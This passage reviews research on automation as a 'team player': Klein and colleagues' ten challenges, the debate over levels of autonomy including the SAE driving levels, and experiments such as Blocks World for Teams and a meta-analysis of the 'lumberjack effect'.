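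The fourth challenge is directability, which means that people must be able to change what an agent does while it is running. The proposed remedy is policies, which were also the favoured remedy for predictability. Policies are explicit rules about what an agent may and may not do. For example, a supervisor might forbid a robot to enter a certain corridor while people are working there. People can change a policy without rewriting the agent's program, and separate software enforces it, so a faulty agent cannot bypass it. Within its scope, a policy also makes behaviour more predictable. Some researchers went further and let software adjust the policies as circumstances changed, but that brings back the problem of predictability, because people must then predict the adjustments.

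Policies also solve only part of the problem of directing a machine. They set limits on what it does, but people often want to influence its actions within those limits. The 737 crew who suddenly had to hold altitude and turn left needed a quick way to redirect the aircraft, which better prohibitions would not have given them.

The fifth challenge is to reveal status and intentions. Agents should make their targets, abilities, changes and upcoming actions obvious to the people who work with them. The authors recommend this because people usually predict a colleague's actions by asking what they would do in the colleague's place, which seldom works for a machine. This recommendation contradicts the common design advice that good automation should go almost unnoticed.

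The sixth challenge is that an agent must also interpret the signals people give. These include deliberate signals, like a spoken request, as well as a pause, a faster pace of work or a mark on a shared chart. Few agents of the time could understand any of these well. Some researchers were trying to infer an operator's mental state from physiological measurements. Woods and Charles Billings doubted that this would achieve much, because they thought people and machines differ too deeply in their ability to coordinate.

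The seventh challenge is that agents must be able to negotiate goals. They must tell people what they are trying to do and what else they could try, so that the team can choose again when the situation changes. The eighth is that planning technology must be collaborative, which means treating every plan as provisional. Conventional planning software took a set of goals and produced a complete plan, as if nothing would need discussion later. Replanning mid-job is difficult because each member of the team has finished a different part of the old plan. "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'" cites James Allen and George Ferguson's "collaboration management agent" as a promising start. This program kept track of the overall plan, looked for failures that were becoming likely, assessed proposed changes and brought in more capable agents when one could not handle its task. It also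 adjusted its messages to the recipient, for instance by giving a person a graphical display that would be useless to another program.

### The price of attention

The ninth challenge is attention management. Members of a good team point out what matters to each other without burying it in detail. Likewise, a machine has to tell people about important changes, which they would otherwise have to discover for themselves, without sending so many trivial messages that the important ones are hard to find.

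Simple alarms handle this badly, as the flight-deck studies found. Klein and colleagues blame the fixed threshold, since the same reading may be normal in one situation and alarming in another. Sarter and her colleagues had more success signalling changes in the automation through touch. Pilots could feel that something had changed without interrupting what they were doing, and look into it only if the change was unexpected.

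Whether a message is worth an interruption also depends on what the other person is doing. Air traffic controllers have asked pilots for information in the middle of a checklist, and the pilots then skipped a critical step. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, each team of flight controllers talked over its own audio channel. To avoid interrupting at a bad time, a controller who needed to speak to someone on another team first listened to that team's channel to judge how busy the person was. Software can manage attention in a similar way only if it can observe the person's work and interpret the signals it picks up.

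Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give designers a scale of how assertive a technology can be. It runs from showing nothing, through displaying information neutrally, highlighting some of it, recommending an action, interrupting, and blocking further work, to taking control. They advise using as little assertiveness as the situation allows, because a forceful message that is wrong can seriously harm a person's performance. They class any technology that filters information or draws an inference, including all AI, as at least moderately assertive.

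The last challenge is to control the cost of coordination. A Compact commits people to sending signals, watching each other and explaining themselves, and all of this takes time. Klein and colleagues list four kinds of cost:

- waiting for somebody else to finish
- the effort of handing work over
- effort wasted in the old direction before everyone has heard of a new one
- the extra difficulty of tracing a fault when several parties could have caused it

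A 400-metre relay usually has four runners. With 24, each would be fresher, but the time lost in handing over the baton would outweigh the gain.

People are good at limiting this effort. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) found that speakers and listeners try to minimize their joint effort. A speaker offers a short description, and if the listener lets the conversation move on, both treat it as understood. A machine that asks for confirmation of every step ignores the other party's effort. The authors estimate that requesting a receipt for an email takes each person five or ten seconds. As one way to limit such effort, they cite work by Eric Horvitz, whose software weighed the expected benefit of interrupting a user against the disruption.

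The tenth challenge limits the other nine, because revealing intentions, negotiating goals and confirming that a partner has understood all take attention. A designer who maximized all nine would produce a machine that people could not bear to work with, so the challenges are better read as trade-offs than as a checklist.

### A drone in rising wind

A hypothetical example shows how the challenges interact. An inspector is photographing the underside of a bridge with a drone that holds its own position. When the wind rises, the drone leans into it and uses more power, and the pictures stay sharp. If the wind keeps rising, the motors will reach their limit and the drone will drift towards the bridge.

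Under a Basic Compact, the drone has to signal before it drops out, while the inspector can still do something. But it does not yet know that it will fail. Tambe extended his rule to cover this kind of uncertainty. An agent should tell its partner to end the task if

δ × τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ) × C<sub>n</sub>

Here δ is the probability that the task has become impossible, and C<sub>n</sub> is the nuisance of a false alarm. The other symbols mean the same as before.

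Suppose a collision does 100 units of harm, a message 1, and a false alarm 10, and there is a 90% chance that the inspector has not noticed the wind. The drone should speak up once δ passes 11%. If the inspector is climbing a ladder, a false alarm might do 50 units of harm, which raises the threshold to about 36%. If the inspector is standing still again and a clear gauge shows how much motor power remains, the chance that he or she is unaware of the problem may fall to 10%, and the threshold becomes 55%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a fixed alarm works poorly. An alarm set at 11% would interrupt the inspector on the ladder too early, while one set at 36% would come too late for an inspector who is free to respond and has no gauge. The example also suggests that observability can be worth the effort of providing it, since a person who can see the drone's effort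 needs fewer interruptions.

The calculation depends on knowing the inspector's state. A gauge lowers the chance of surprise only if the inspector looks at it. Unless the drone can tell whether the inspector has looked, it is in the same position as the brigade commander. STEAM used rough values such as low, medium and high for its probabilities, and its designers had to supply the costs. STEAM also had a milder message, which warned of a threat to the task without calling for an end to it. The drone might use such a message to report that it is still holding position but the wind is near the limit.

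The inspector then needs choices. If the drone offers only "continue" or "return home", the inspector has to risk the drone or lose the remaining pictures. A drone that can negotiate goals could propose backing away three metres and accepting less detail, or photographing the sheltered side first. The inspector might choose to finish one picture of the exposed side because of a suspected crack there that the drone has no information about. If the drone backed away without announcing it, it could startle someone who was about to steer it sideways, even if the move was sensible.

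All of this assumes that the drone can detect when it is in trouble. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that automation cannot reliably tell when its picture of the world is wrong. If a sensor underestimates the wind, δ stays low and the drone stays silent, whatever the rule. They propose showing the machine's interpretation next to independent evidence, so that a person can notice a mismatch. The controller could show the drone's calculated position beside a live view of the bridge. The inspector might then see the steel getting closer while the position readout stayed the same.

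### A reduced Compact

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'" does not expect machines to meet its challenges in full. It argues that no automation that existed or was in prospect in 2004 could enter into the kind of Compact that people make with each other. It suggests that some agents might one day join a reduced version, as a young child or a novice does. Such a partner takes instructions too literally, misses nuance, anticipates poorly and does not always notice what matters, so the people on the team have to compensate.

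Klein and colleagues compare automated help with a five-year-old who helps with the dishes. The adult may work just as hard as before, but at watching the child instead of washing plates. A machine with a reduced Compact may still be worth having, but its designers need to account for the work of supervising it.

The challenges came from case studies and theory, and were presented partly as a guide for research. Designers were slow to take them up. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) thought forty years of guidance from cognitive systems engineering had lacked large-scale impact partly because nobody had put it into language and tools that designers could use. They drew up ten requirements for machines. Jalaeian and colleagues reworked these into fourteen heuristics after reviewing 120 articles and collecting comments from 21 practitioners. The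 comments helped make the heuristics clearer and more practical, but Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation.

Some parts of a Compact are much easier for a machine to carry out than others. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to tell other drivers not to expect the car to follow the usual rules. The signal works between strangers, and the other drivers do not need to know the reason for it. A machine could signal just as plainly whenever it left the conditions its designers had planned for, as long as it could recognize that it had.

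## Why do the critics reject levels of autonomy, and how do defenders answer?

None of the ten challenges requires a machine to have more or less autonomy. The drone's level of autonomy would be the same whether or not it warned the inspector about the wind. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues listed six problems with levels. Bradshaw and colleagues repeated all six in 2013 and added a seventh, that levels leave out what people need from a machine. A designer who uses levels still has to require separately that the machine be usable, useful, understandable and observable.

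The fullest reply came in March 2018, in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. It opened with an article by David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop another set of levels, followed by commentaries from other specialists, including Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the 2000 revision. The contributors did not divide neatly into critics and defenders. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan himself doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines. He expected the design of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience, art, and trial and error.

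### Taskwork and teamwork

Sheridan and Verplank's original table has six functions. Three of them (getting options, selecting an action and starting it) are taskwork, which a party working alone would still have to do. The other three (requesting options, approving an action and telling the other party what happened) are teamwork, which is necessary only because there are two parties.

Johnson and colleagues object that the scale mixes changes in the computer's taskwork with changes in how it communicates. From level 3 to level 4, the computer takes on more taskwork by reducing a shortlist to one recommendation. From level 7 to level 8, it does the same taskwork but reports only if the person asks. Someone who hears only that a system has moved up a level cannot tell whether the machine now does more or communicates less.

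Johnson and colleagues think the 2000 revision doesn't solve this problem, because its four scales only sort the taskwork more finely than the original single scale did. The hypothetical aid for air traffic controllers has a level on each scale, but none of these levels shows whether the controller can find out why the aid suggested a turn, or can tell the aid that the pilot has refused.

Defenders could also reply that the critics are attacking a simplified table. The critics partly agree, since they direct their criticism at the condensed list. Restoring the human column and the arrows would answer some of their complaint. But two systems at the same level can have different dependencies, so the level number adds little for a designer who has the full diagram.

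### Are the levels in order?

People who reproduce the condensed list often label level 1 "low" and level 10 "high", which implies that each step up brings more autonomy. Johnson and colleagues question this with the example of a computer that filters the options. If the person has no other way to learn what the options are, whoever filters them may have more power than whoever makes the final choice, even though getting options seems like a lesser function than selecting one.

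Suppose a computer helps a coastguard coordinator decide where to send a lifeboat, and it has found twenty areas worth searching. One design shows the coordinator three of them to choose from, which is level 3. Another recommends one area and waits for approval, which is level 5, but leaves the other nineteen on the screen. The second design ranks higher on the scale, yet the first rules out seventeen areas without the coordinator's knowledge, so the coordinator can't choose any of them.

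This objection applies to only part of the scale. Levels 2 to 4 are in order by how much sifting the computer does, and levels 5 to 10 are in order because each step takes away some of the person's say or some of what the person learns. The problem arises when these two sequences are joined. To rank the two lifeboat computers, somebody would have to decide how many hidden options outweigh the right to refuse, and the answer depends on the job. Any single scale would have this problem, however its levels were worded.

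The two senses of autonomy cause a similar difficulty. Johnson and colleagues point out that their version of level 6 fits three descriptions:

- It is semi-autonomous, because 6 is near the middle of a scale of 10.
- It is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because the computer can do all the taskwork.
- It has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because the computer waits for the person's requests and approval.

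The third description fits their diagram better than it fits the condensed list, where a level 6 computer acts by itself once the time for a veto runs out. Even so, the first two descriptions conflict.

There is also a way to keep the idea of order and give it a firmer basis. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, observe that Sheridan's levels take a machine's capability for granted and describe a relationship, namely who may start, stop or interrupt the machine's behaviour. They propose levels based on capability instead. A robot's behaviour potential (BP) is the set of all the courses of events its program can produce within a time limit. Its success potential (SP) is the subset of these that reach the goal. The robot's "fulfilment" is the size of the second set divided by the size of the first:

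Fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A robot that always succeeds has a fulfilment of 1 and needs no help. A robot with a fulfilment of 0.6 fails 40% of the time and may need a person's help when it does.

Such a ratio can rank any two robots, but it can hide differences that matter. Imagine two delivery robots that each complete 80 of 100 possible journeys in a hospital. One cannot open doors and the other cannot use the lifts. They have the same fulfilment but need help in different places. Neither can complete every journey the other can, so comparing the journeys themselves would not rank one above the other. The ratio also depends on the surroundings. In a simulation by Goodrich and colleagues, a robot had to cross a grid of squares past a wall. Its fulfilment was low when it moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time, and high when it did so 90% of the time, had more time and gave more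 weight to distant rewards. Ranking robots by this ratio is sound, but only for a stated goal, time limit and environment.

### How big is the task?

Johnson and colleagues make the same point about the ten levels, using the robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The cars had to navigate a course without a driver. Those that succeeded were fully autonomous at that task, but they could not have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Some of the cars that failed could follow a road but not deal with traffic. The natural label for them would be semi-autonomous, which indicates only that they could not do everything alone. If the task had been to follow an empty road, the same cars would have been fully autonomous.

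Almost any machine can reach the top of the scale if its task is small enough. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household thermostat, which needs no help to keep a room at the right temperature but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They conclude that autonomy describes how a machine, its work and its situation fit together, rather than a component that engineers can install.

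Kaber and Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her research on how well people keep track of a changing situation, see levels as a remedy for this vagueness. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), they think levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by setting out the ways a person and a machine can share control of a given function.

A level has a definite meaning when it describes a given function, such as the single decisive step that Sheridan and Verplank had in mind. For example, "The car brakes for obstacles without asking, and then tells the driver" is clear about braking. The objection about task size therefore applies to giving one level to a whole robot or a whole mission, which is a misuse of levels. But if each function gets its own level, a system with two hundred functions has two hundred levels. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022) describes how the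 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), where Kaliardos works, approves new types of aircraft. Specialists may examine hundreds of functions and how they affect each other. They do not use categories of automation, because these hide details that matter for safety.

### Level 6, step by step

Johnson and colleagues used their version of level 6 to show what a designer can miss by thinking in levels. They took each step in the exchange between person and computer, and asked what each party needs from the other. The main entries are:

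| Step | The person needs from the computer | The computer needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Its status and availability | A request, and information about the surroundings and the supervisor |
| Selecting an action | The options, their ranking and the factors behind it | A request, and the person's preferences |
| Starting the action | A proposed action, the reasons for it and how confident the computer is | Approval, and any limits on the activity |
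| Reporting | Progress, and the state of the action and the surroundings | Instructions on what to report, when, how and to whom |

They then made one change, having the computer choose an action as soon as it has found the options instead of waiting for a request. This might count as a higher level of autonomy, since the computer now does two steps in a row without the person.

The computer no longer depends on the person to start the selection, so the person has less power to direct it. The person also no longer receives the options, so they can observe less of what the computer is doing. Both losses make it harder for the team to benefit from what the person knows.

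In the lifeboat example, suppose a fisherman has just phoned the coordinator about a light in the fourteenth of the twenty areas. In the first design, the computer presents the list and waits, and the coordinator sees the fourteenth area on it and mentions the call. After the change, the computer proposes only the third area. The coordinator can still refuse, but without the list has less to base that decision on, and may not realize that the computer ever considered the fourteenth area.

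A designer could let the computer select unasked and still display the whole list of options beside its choice. The level would be the same as in the version without the list, but the coordinator would have a much better chance of catching a mistake. The example therefore supports the critics by showing that two designs at the same level can differ in an important way, but it does not prove that raising the level always harms observability.

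The analysis also does not settle which design is better. The table shows what the team would lose if the computer made the selection, but not how often that loss would matter. If a boat has to leave within a minute, saving one exchange may matter more than making sure the coordinator knows the options. Johnson and colleagues write that a designer might need to analyse the risks of leaving the selection to the computer.

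Level 6 also has a gap. Its description says the computer informs the person of its choice "in plenty of time to stop it", but the six functions include approving an action, not stopping one. Suppose the coordinator is called away to the phone. The boat stays in harbour if it needs the coordinator's approval, but leaves if the coordinator only has the right to stop it. Sheridan and Verplank knew that people need to stop machines, since the operator in their nut-and-bolt example had a button for it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that oversimplification may explain the omission.

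To stop an action in time, the person must watch and judge what the computer is doing while it prepares to act. Adding a stop function to the list would be easy but would not show this, because the diagram presents one step after another. Most teamwork happens at the same time as the work. While the computer counts down, the coordinator may be reading a new weather report, and either may receive information that the other should have.

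Kaber and Endsley answer part of this criticism by pointing out that a system can change its level from moment to moment. This is a good reply to the objection that levels commit a designer to a static division of work, but it does not deal with activities that overlap. A designer could give each activity its own changing level, but would still have to work out how the activities affect each other, as the autopilot's and the crew's activities did on the 747 over the Pacific.

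### Two axes instead of one

Bradshaw and colleagues offer designers a diagram with two axes in place of a single scale. Self-sufficiency increases from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top. Each corner represents a different problem:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Poor understanding |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

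A machine in the bottom left corner can do little and has little freedom, so its operator has to do the work. Engineers usually respond by building more capable machines. Capability and freedom rise together along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Over-trust lies on one side of this diagonal, and under-reliance, the error NASA made with its early Mars rovers, lies on the other.

The most original part of the diagram is the top right corner, where a highly capable machine has the freedom to match. Such a machine would count as a success on a single scale, but Bradshaw and colleagues place a problem there too, because people often fail to understand what the machine is doing, as with Woods's "strong, silent" automation. A better balance between capability and freedom cannot solve this problem, because the two already match.

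Both of the diagram's axes are still ordered scales, and a machine has no fixed place on either until somebody specifies the task and the situation. The poor understanding in the top right corner also depends on something neither axis measures, since people might understand one machine far better than another that is equally capable and equally free. Bradshaw and colleagues recommend "at least" these two dimensions, which leaves room for others. Much of their own criticism would apply to the diagram if it replaced levels, but it is useful for showing what a single level leaves out.

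### What can a designer do with a level?

Johnson and colleagues also complain that levels give designers no guidance. In their view, a designer who has chosen a level can only build the system, try it, then build another and compare. Several of the 2018 defences addressed this complaint.

Sheridan replied that he had never meant the levels as a prescription for designing automation. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, quotes this remark while arguing against levels for cars. The 1978 report supports him, since it used the levels to set out a designer's options. If the levels only describe options, it is unfair to blame them for not telling designers which to choose. But the 2000 revision, which Sheridan co-wrote, did advise designers on how to choose a level, so critics of that advice are not misreading him.

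Kaber and Endsley claimed more for levels than Sheridan did. They argued that levels provide a systematic way to determine how automation affects people's workload, performance and awareness of the situation. That claim depends on whether experiments find consistent effects. They also argued that levels are central to decisions every designer must make. Somebody must eventually decide whether the coordinator or the computer sends the boat, but the need for a decision does not show that a scale helps designers make it.

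The sharpest exchange set Kaber against Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the operators of complex plants such as nuclear power stations. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they report that Kaber defended levels as "handy" and as the best thing human factors researchers could offer designers until a replacement appeared. They answered that a model that predicts poorly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory the evidence does not support.

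They also gave two examples of practitioners who had tried levels and given them up. Several airlines had policies that defined levels of autonomy on the flight deck as a simple ladder. An FAA working group reported in 2013 that these airlines later concluded no such ladder existed. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttles and the flight computer independently and in many combinations, so the airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

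The other example came from oil drilling, where a group of engineers had discussed levels of autonomy over five or six meetings. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oilfield services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

The airline example is stronger because the airlines had worked with the levels in training and daily operations, while silence in one room is weak evidence about a whole industry. Neither example shows that levels are useless at the start of a project, when engineers are still deciding roughly what kind of system to build. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, assigned the methods from the special issue to different stages of a system's life. In this scheme, the original levels belong to the concept stage, where they help to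 identify feasible ways of dividing the work. Coactive design, the method that Johnson and colleagues developed from their critique, is used from detailed design through testing and operation.

The critics reject this compromise because they hold that designers need to understand how people and machines will depend on each other before deciding what to automate. A team that picks a level of autonomy first may discover these dependencies only after it has settled who does what. The order matters less if the team is willing to revisit its first decision, which in practice depends on how much money it has already spent.

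Other contributors accepted levels as a simplification but disagreed about how serious its drawbacks were. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. In Kaber's summary, Christopher Miller, who designs systems that let people delegate tasks to machines, thought that dividing a complex problem into levels could reveal some causes and effects but left out details that designers need. Miller wanted more attention to how people and machines negotiate who does what. Neelam Naikar, who studies how organizations adapt their work, objected that levels show who does a task but not who else could do it, which is a serious omission when conditions change and somebody has to step in.

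The National Academies committee sided with the defenders, stating in its report that Kaber and Endsley had refuted the criticisms. "Refuted" is too strong, and Endsley chaired the committee. Its members also included Miller and two other contributors to the special issue who had seen serious limits in levels, John Lee and Mary Cummings. The committee defended levels as a tool for research, but in the same chapter it agreed with the critics that designers lack methods for analysing in detail how people and machines need to interact. It named the work of Johnson and his colleagues as a promising start.

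Some of the doubts raised in 2018 also apply to the critics. Johnson and colleagues wrote that an analysis of interdependence has a great deal of predictive power, but their 2011 essay supported this with a worked example and no experiment. If Sheridan is right that design will remain largely trial and error, designers will still have to build a system and try it, whatever method they use. Jamieson and Skraaning sympathized with the idea of machines as teammates, but warned designers not to fixate on teamwork or trust instead of levels. In their work on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should talk to it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

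### The levels on cars

The levels that most people have heard of are those for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has adopted them. In outline, they are:

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives no continuous control of steering or speed | Drives |
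| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and takes over when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and copes if something fails | Does not need to take over in those conditions |
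| 5 | Full | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Rides as a passenger |

Kaber cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they are useful. Levels appeal to regulators, journalists and engineers from different fields, who need a few shared words for many different systems. SAE says that its levels are a classification that makes communication clearer, and that they impose no requirements.

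Kaliardos grants that the levels may suit this purpose, but shows how much detail they leave out. Steering, controlling speed and responding to objects are three functions. Each can operate normally or in a fallback mode after a failure, which makes six. Each of the six may or may not include checking that conditions are suitable, which makes twelve, and separating decisions from actions makes twenty-four. Either the person or the car could handle each of these, and SAE's six levels cover only a few of the possible combinations. For example, a car that only steers and a car that only controls its speed can both be at Level 1, although their drivers have different jobs.

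Level 2 attracts the most criticism. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention. But according to the article in Communications of the ACM, the design of Level 2 cars made such accidents foreseeable. The car steers and controls its speed continuously, leaving the driver to monitor the road and take over at once when something goes wrong. Fitts and his colleagues had warned in 1951 that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

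The article goes too far in blaming the levels themselves for this arrangement, because SAE's standard did not require Tesla to build the car as it did. Another manufacturer could build a Level 2 car that checks whether the driver is watching and gives earlier, clearer warnings. But both cars would be at Level 2, so the level is a poor guide to safety.

A descriptive scale is more likely to be misused when regulators base rules on it. In 2020, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. Under SAE's standard, a level reflects the manufacturer's stated intention for the system, not a measurement. In a state that regulates only Level 3 and above, whether the rules apply therefore depends on how the manufacturer describes its system.

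Even those who favour levels have found fault with the SAE levels of driving automation. Kaber thought Level 3 should give the person a larger part in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and stepping in. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018), which Sheridan co-wrote, analysed ways to improve the definition of the same level. Jamieson and Skraaning noted that the SAE standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both act on the functions it uses to define driving.

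The six levels probably don't help the public much. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a white paper from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that consumers are often confused about what automated cars can do. It proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This is still a scale, with two levels instead of six, and it suits its purpose because a person behind the wheel most needs to know whether somebody has to keep watching the road. An engineer designing the switch from riding back to driving needs to know much more, starting with how the car will detect whether the driver has noticed the switch.

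## Does raising a machine's autonomy help or harm the team?

In defending levels, Kaber and Endsley assume that moving a machine up a level affects people in consistent ways. The critics expect extra autonomy to help only until people lose track of what the machine is doing, and to harm the team after that.

Experiments suggest that raising a machine's autonomy can both help and harm the team. It usually improves routine work and reduces the person's workload, but in several studies it also made people slower or less likely to step in when the machine made a mistake. The reason is harder to establish, because raising the machine's autonomy in these experiments usually also changed what people knew about its actions.

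### Blocks World for Teams

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested the critics' prediction with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each move a figure around nine rooms of coloured blocks. Together they must deliver blocks to a drop zone in a given order of colours. Neither can see the other, and each sees only the blocks in the room it is in, so they can easily waste time by fetching the same colour or searching the same room twice.

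To rule out over-trust, the researchers programmed the agent to make no mistakes and to remember everything it had seen. They also gave the person only the highest-level commands that each version of the agent could carry out, so that nobody could under-rely on it. They expected two opposing effects to remain. As the agent did more by itself, the burden of managing it should fall and its opacity should rise. Opacity is the inability of team members to stay aware of what another member is doing and will do.

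Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played once with each of four versions, or treatments:

| Treatment | What the person commands | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a particular colour | Which room to search next |
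| 4 | Achieving the whole goal | Which room to search, which colour to go for, and whether to search or deliver |

In every treatment, the agent reported when it had finished an assigned task but gave no other information, such as which rooms it had searched or which block it was carrying.

As expected, the burden fell when the agent had more autonomy, with students ranking it as less demanding and giving it fewer commands. Opacity rose, since they also ranked themselves as less aware of what the agent was doing and would do next. Both trends were statistically significant, with test statistics of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, above the threshold of 7.8. The statistic would have been 72 if all the students had ranked the four treatments identically, so they agreed more about opacity than about burden.

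The effect on performance was less clear. Average completion time improved and then worsened as autonomy increased, as the researchers had predicted. But the differences were not significant (p = 0.20), meaning that differences at least this large would arise about one time in five even if the treatments had no effect. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that treatment 4 was not the fastest for 83% of the students, or 20 out of 24. But if the treatments made no difference, each would be fastest for about a quarter of the students, so we would expect treatment 4 not to be the fastest for about 18 of them.

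The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose, while the students' idle time fell only slightly. The team did not finish noticeably sooner. In treatment 4, some of the agent's extra activity duplicated the student's work, because both players were often holding blocks of the same colour. Each colour appeared only once in the order, so one of those trips was wasted. This hardly ever happened in the other treatments, where the student chose the agent's colour.

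Students lost ten blocks by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them at the wrong time, while the agent lost none. Five of the losses came in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1. Johnson and colleagues attribute those in treatment 1 to the work of commanding every step, and those in treatment 4 to opacity. Both explanations are plausible, but ten mistakes in 96 games are too few to confirm them. The agent also blocked the student's way into a room far more often in treatment 4 than in any other. This is a more direct sign of poor coordination, although waiting outside a door can sometimes be the most efficient choice.

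When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose treatment 3 and 17% chose treatment 4. They also preferred treatment 3 when they ranked the agents they would like to play with again, a significant result. They called its agent predictable, and one reason they gave was that it was "automatic, but still have control". Some praised its low burden even though treatment 4 needed fewer commands, perhaps because wondering what a silent agent is doing is also a burden.

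### The silent agent

These results support the claim that an agent that does more by itself is not always a better partner, which few defenders of levels would dispute. The critics also claim that the trouble comes from neglecting how the players depend on each other, and that better support for coordination would remove it. The experiment did not test this because no version of the agent provided such support.

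Johnson and colleagues left it out deliberately. They admitted that this might seem extreme in a game with such obvious coordination needs, but argued that similarly opaque systems are common. If the agent had announced which colour it was fetching, the students might have avoided most of the duplicated trips, or they might have ignored the messages or found them distracting.

Moving from treatment 3 to treatment 4 changed two things at once. The agent now chose the colour, and students no longer knew which colour it had chosen. In treatment 3, they knew which colour the agent was looking for because they had just told it. Treatment 4 removed that command without giving students another way to learn the colour.

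The researchers also had to rank their treatments, and they used Sheridan and Verplank's levels, which several of the researchers had criticized a year earlier. They combined the levels with neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. The agent made no decisions in treatments 1 and 2, so the levels did little to separate them, and their order depended on neglect tolerance.

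The critics can consistently use a scale to label four versions of one agent while rejecting it as a guide to design. But in doing so they concede something to the scale's defenders, because "more autonomy" was clear enough within a single, well-defined task for the critics to build an experiment on it.

### What human players talk about

A second experiment with the game gives some idea of what the agent might have reported. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe how twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. The players tried to coordinate more often as the order of colours became more complicated.

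About 60% of the players' communication concerned soft interdependence, meaning dependencies that a team can take advantage of but doesn't need in order to finish. For example, players who came across a blue block while looking for a red one told the others, even though the others would have found it eventually. They also announced when they had picked up a block, or asked whether somebody else had.

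When the order of colours was simple, they mostly discussed where the blocks were and who would do what. As the order became more complicated, they shifted mainly to progress updates.

The agent in the first experiment could send almost none of these messages, so its silence is a likely cause of the trouble in treatment 4, but the evidence is indirect. Johnson and colleagues reported no significance tests for the second experiment and did not compare teams that could talk with teams that could not. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether talking helped, since people talk a lot in many situations where it doesn't improve the result.

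### The lumberjack effect

The Blocks World agent never failed, but much of the research on levels of autonomy concerns what happens when automation fails and a person has to take over. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* describes a 2014 meta-analysis in which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on this question. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which builds on the four scales of the 2000 revision. A system has a higher degree of automation if it reaches a higher level on one of those scales or also takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

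The meta-analysis found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But people knew less about the state of the system, and they performed worse when the automation failed and they had to do the task by hand. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

As the degree of automation rose, routine performance tended to improve (an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1), while performance after a failure (−0.34) and awareness of the situation (−0.29) tended to decline. Workload also tended to fall (−0.24), but this trend narrowly missed significance. The losses after a failure seemed greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, though only six of the studies crossed that boundary.

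These averages are fairly rough. Few of the original studies reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study by whether they differed significantly. A small study that missed a real effect therefore counted as showing no effect. Only nine of the studies measured how people coped after a failure.

Experiments since then have found similar costs. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), 41 people each supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible routes for a convoy. Somebody then had to classify each target as friendly, enemy or neutral. The experiment compared four levels:

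- **Manual:** the person classified every target.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested an answer.
- **Consent:** the drone selected an answer, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone filed its answer as solved, and the person could change it afterwards.

People got significantly more targets right with consent and veto than at the two lower levels, and they reported less stress and a lower workload. Part of the improvement needed no teamwork. The drones mislabelled only two of the 24 targets they photographed, so a person who did nothing under veto would still have got 22 right.

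People left more of the two mislabelled targets uncorrected as the level of autonomy rose, and most of all under veto. When they opened a report, they saw the same message under consent and veto. But consent made them deal with every report, while under veto the drone did not need an answer, so they had no particular reason to look. The difference is somewhat uncertain, because the study gave percentages for these corrections without testing them for significance.

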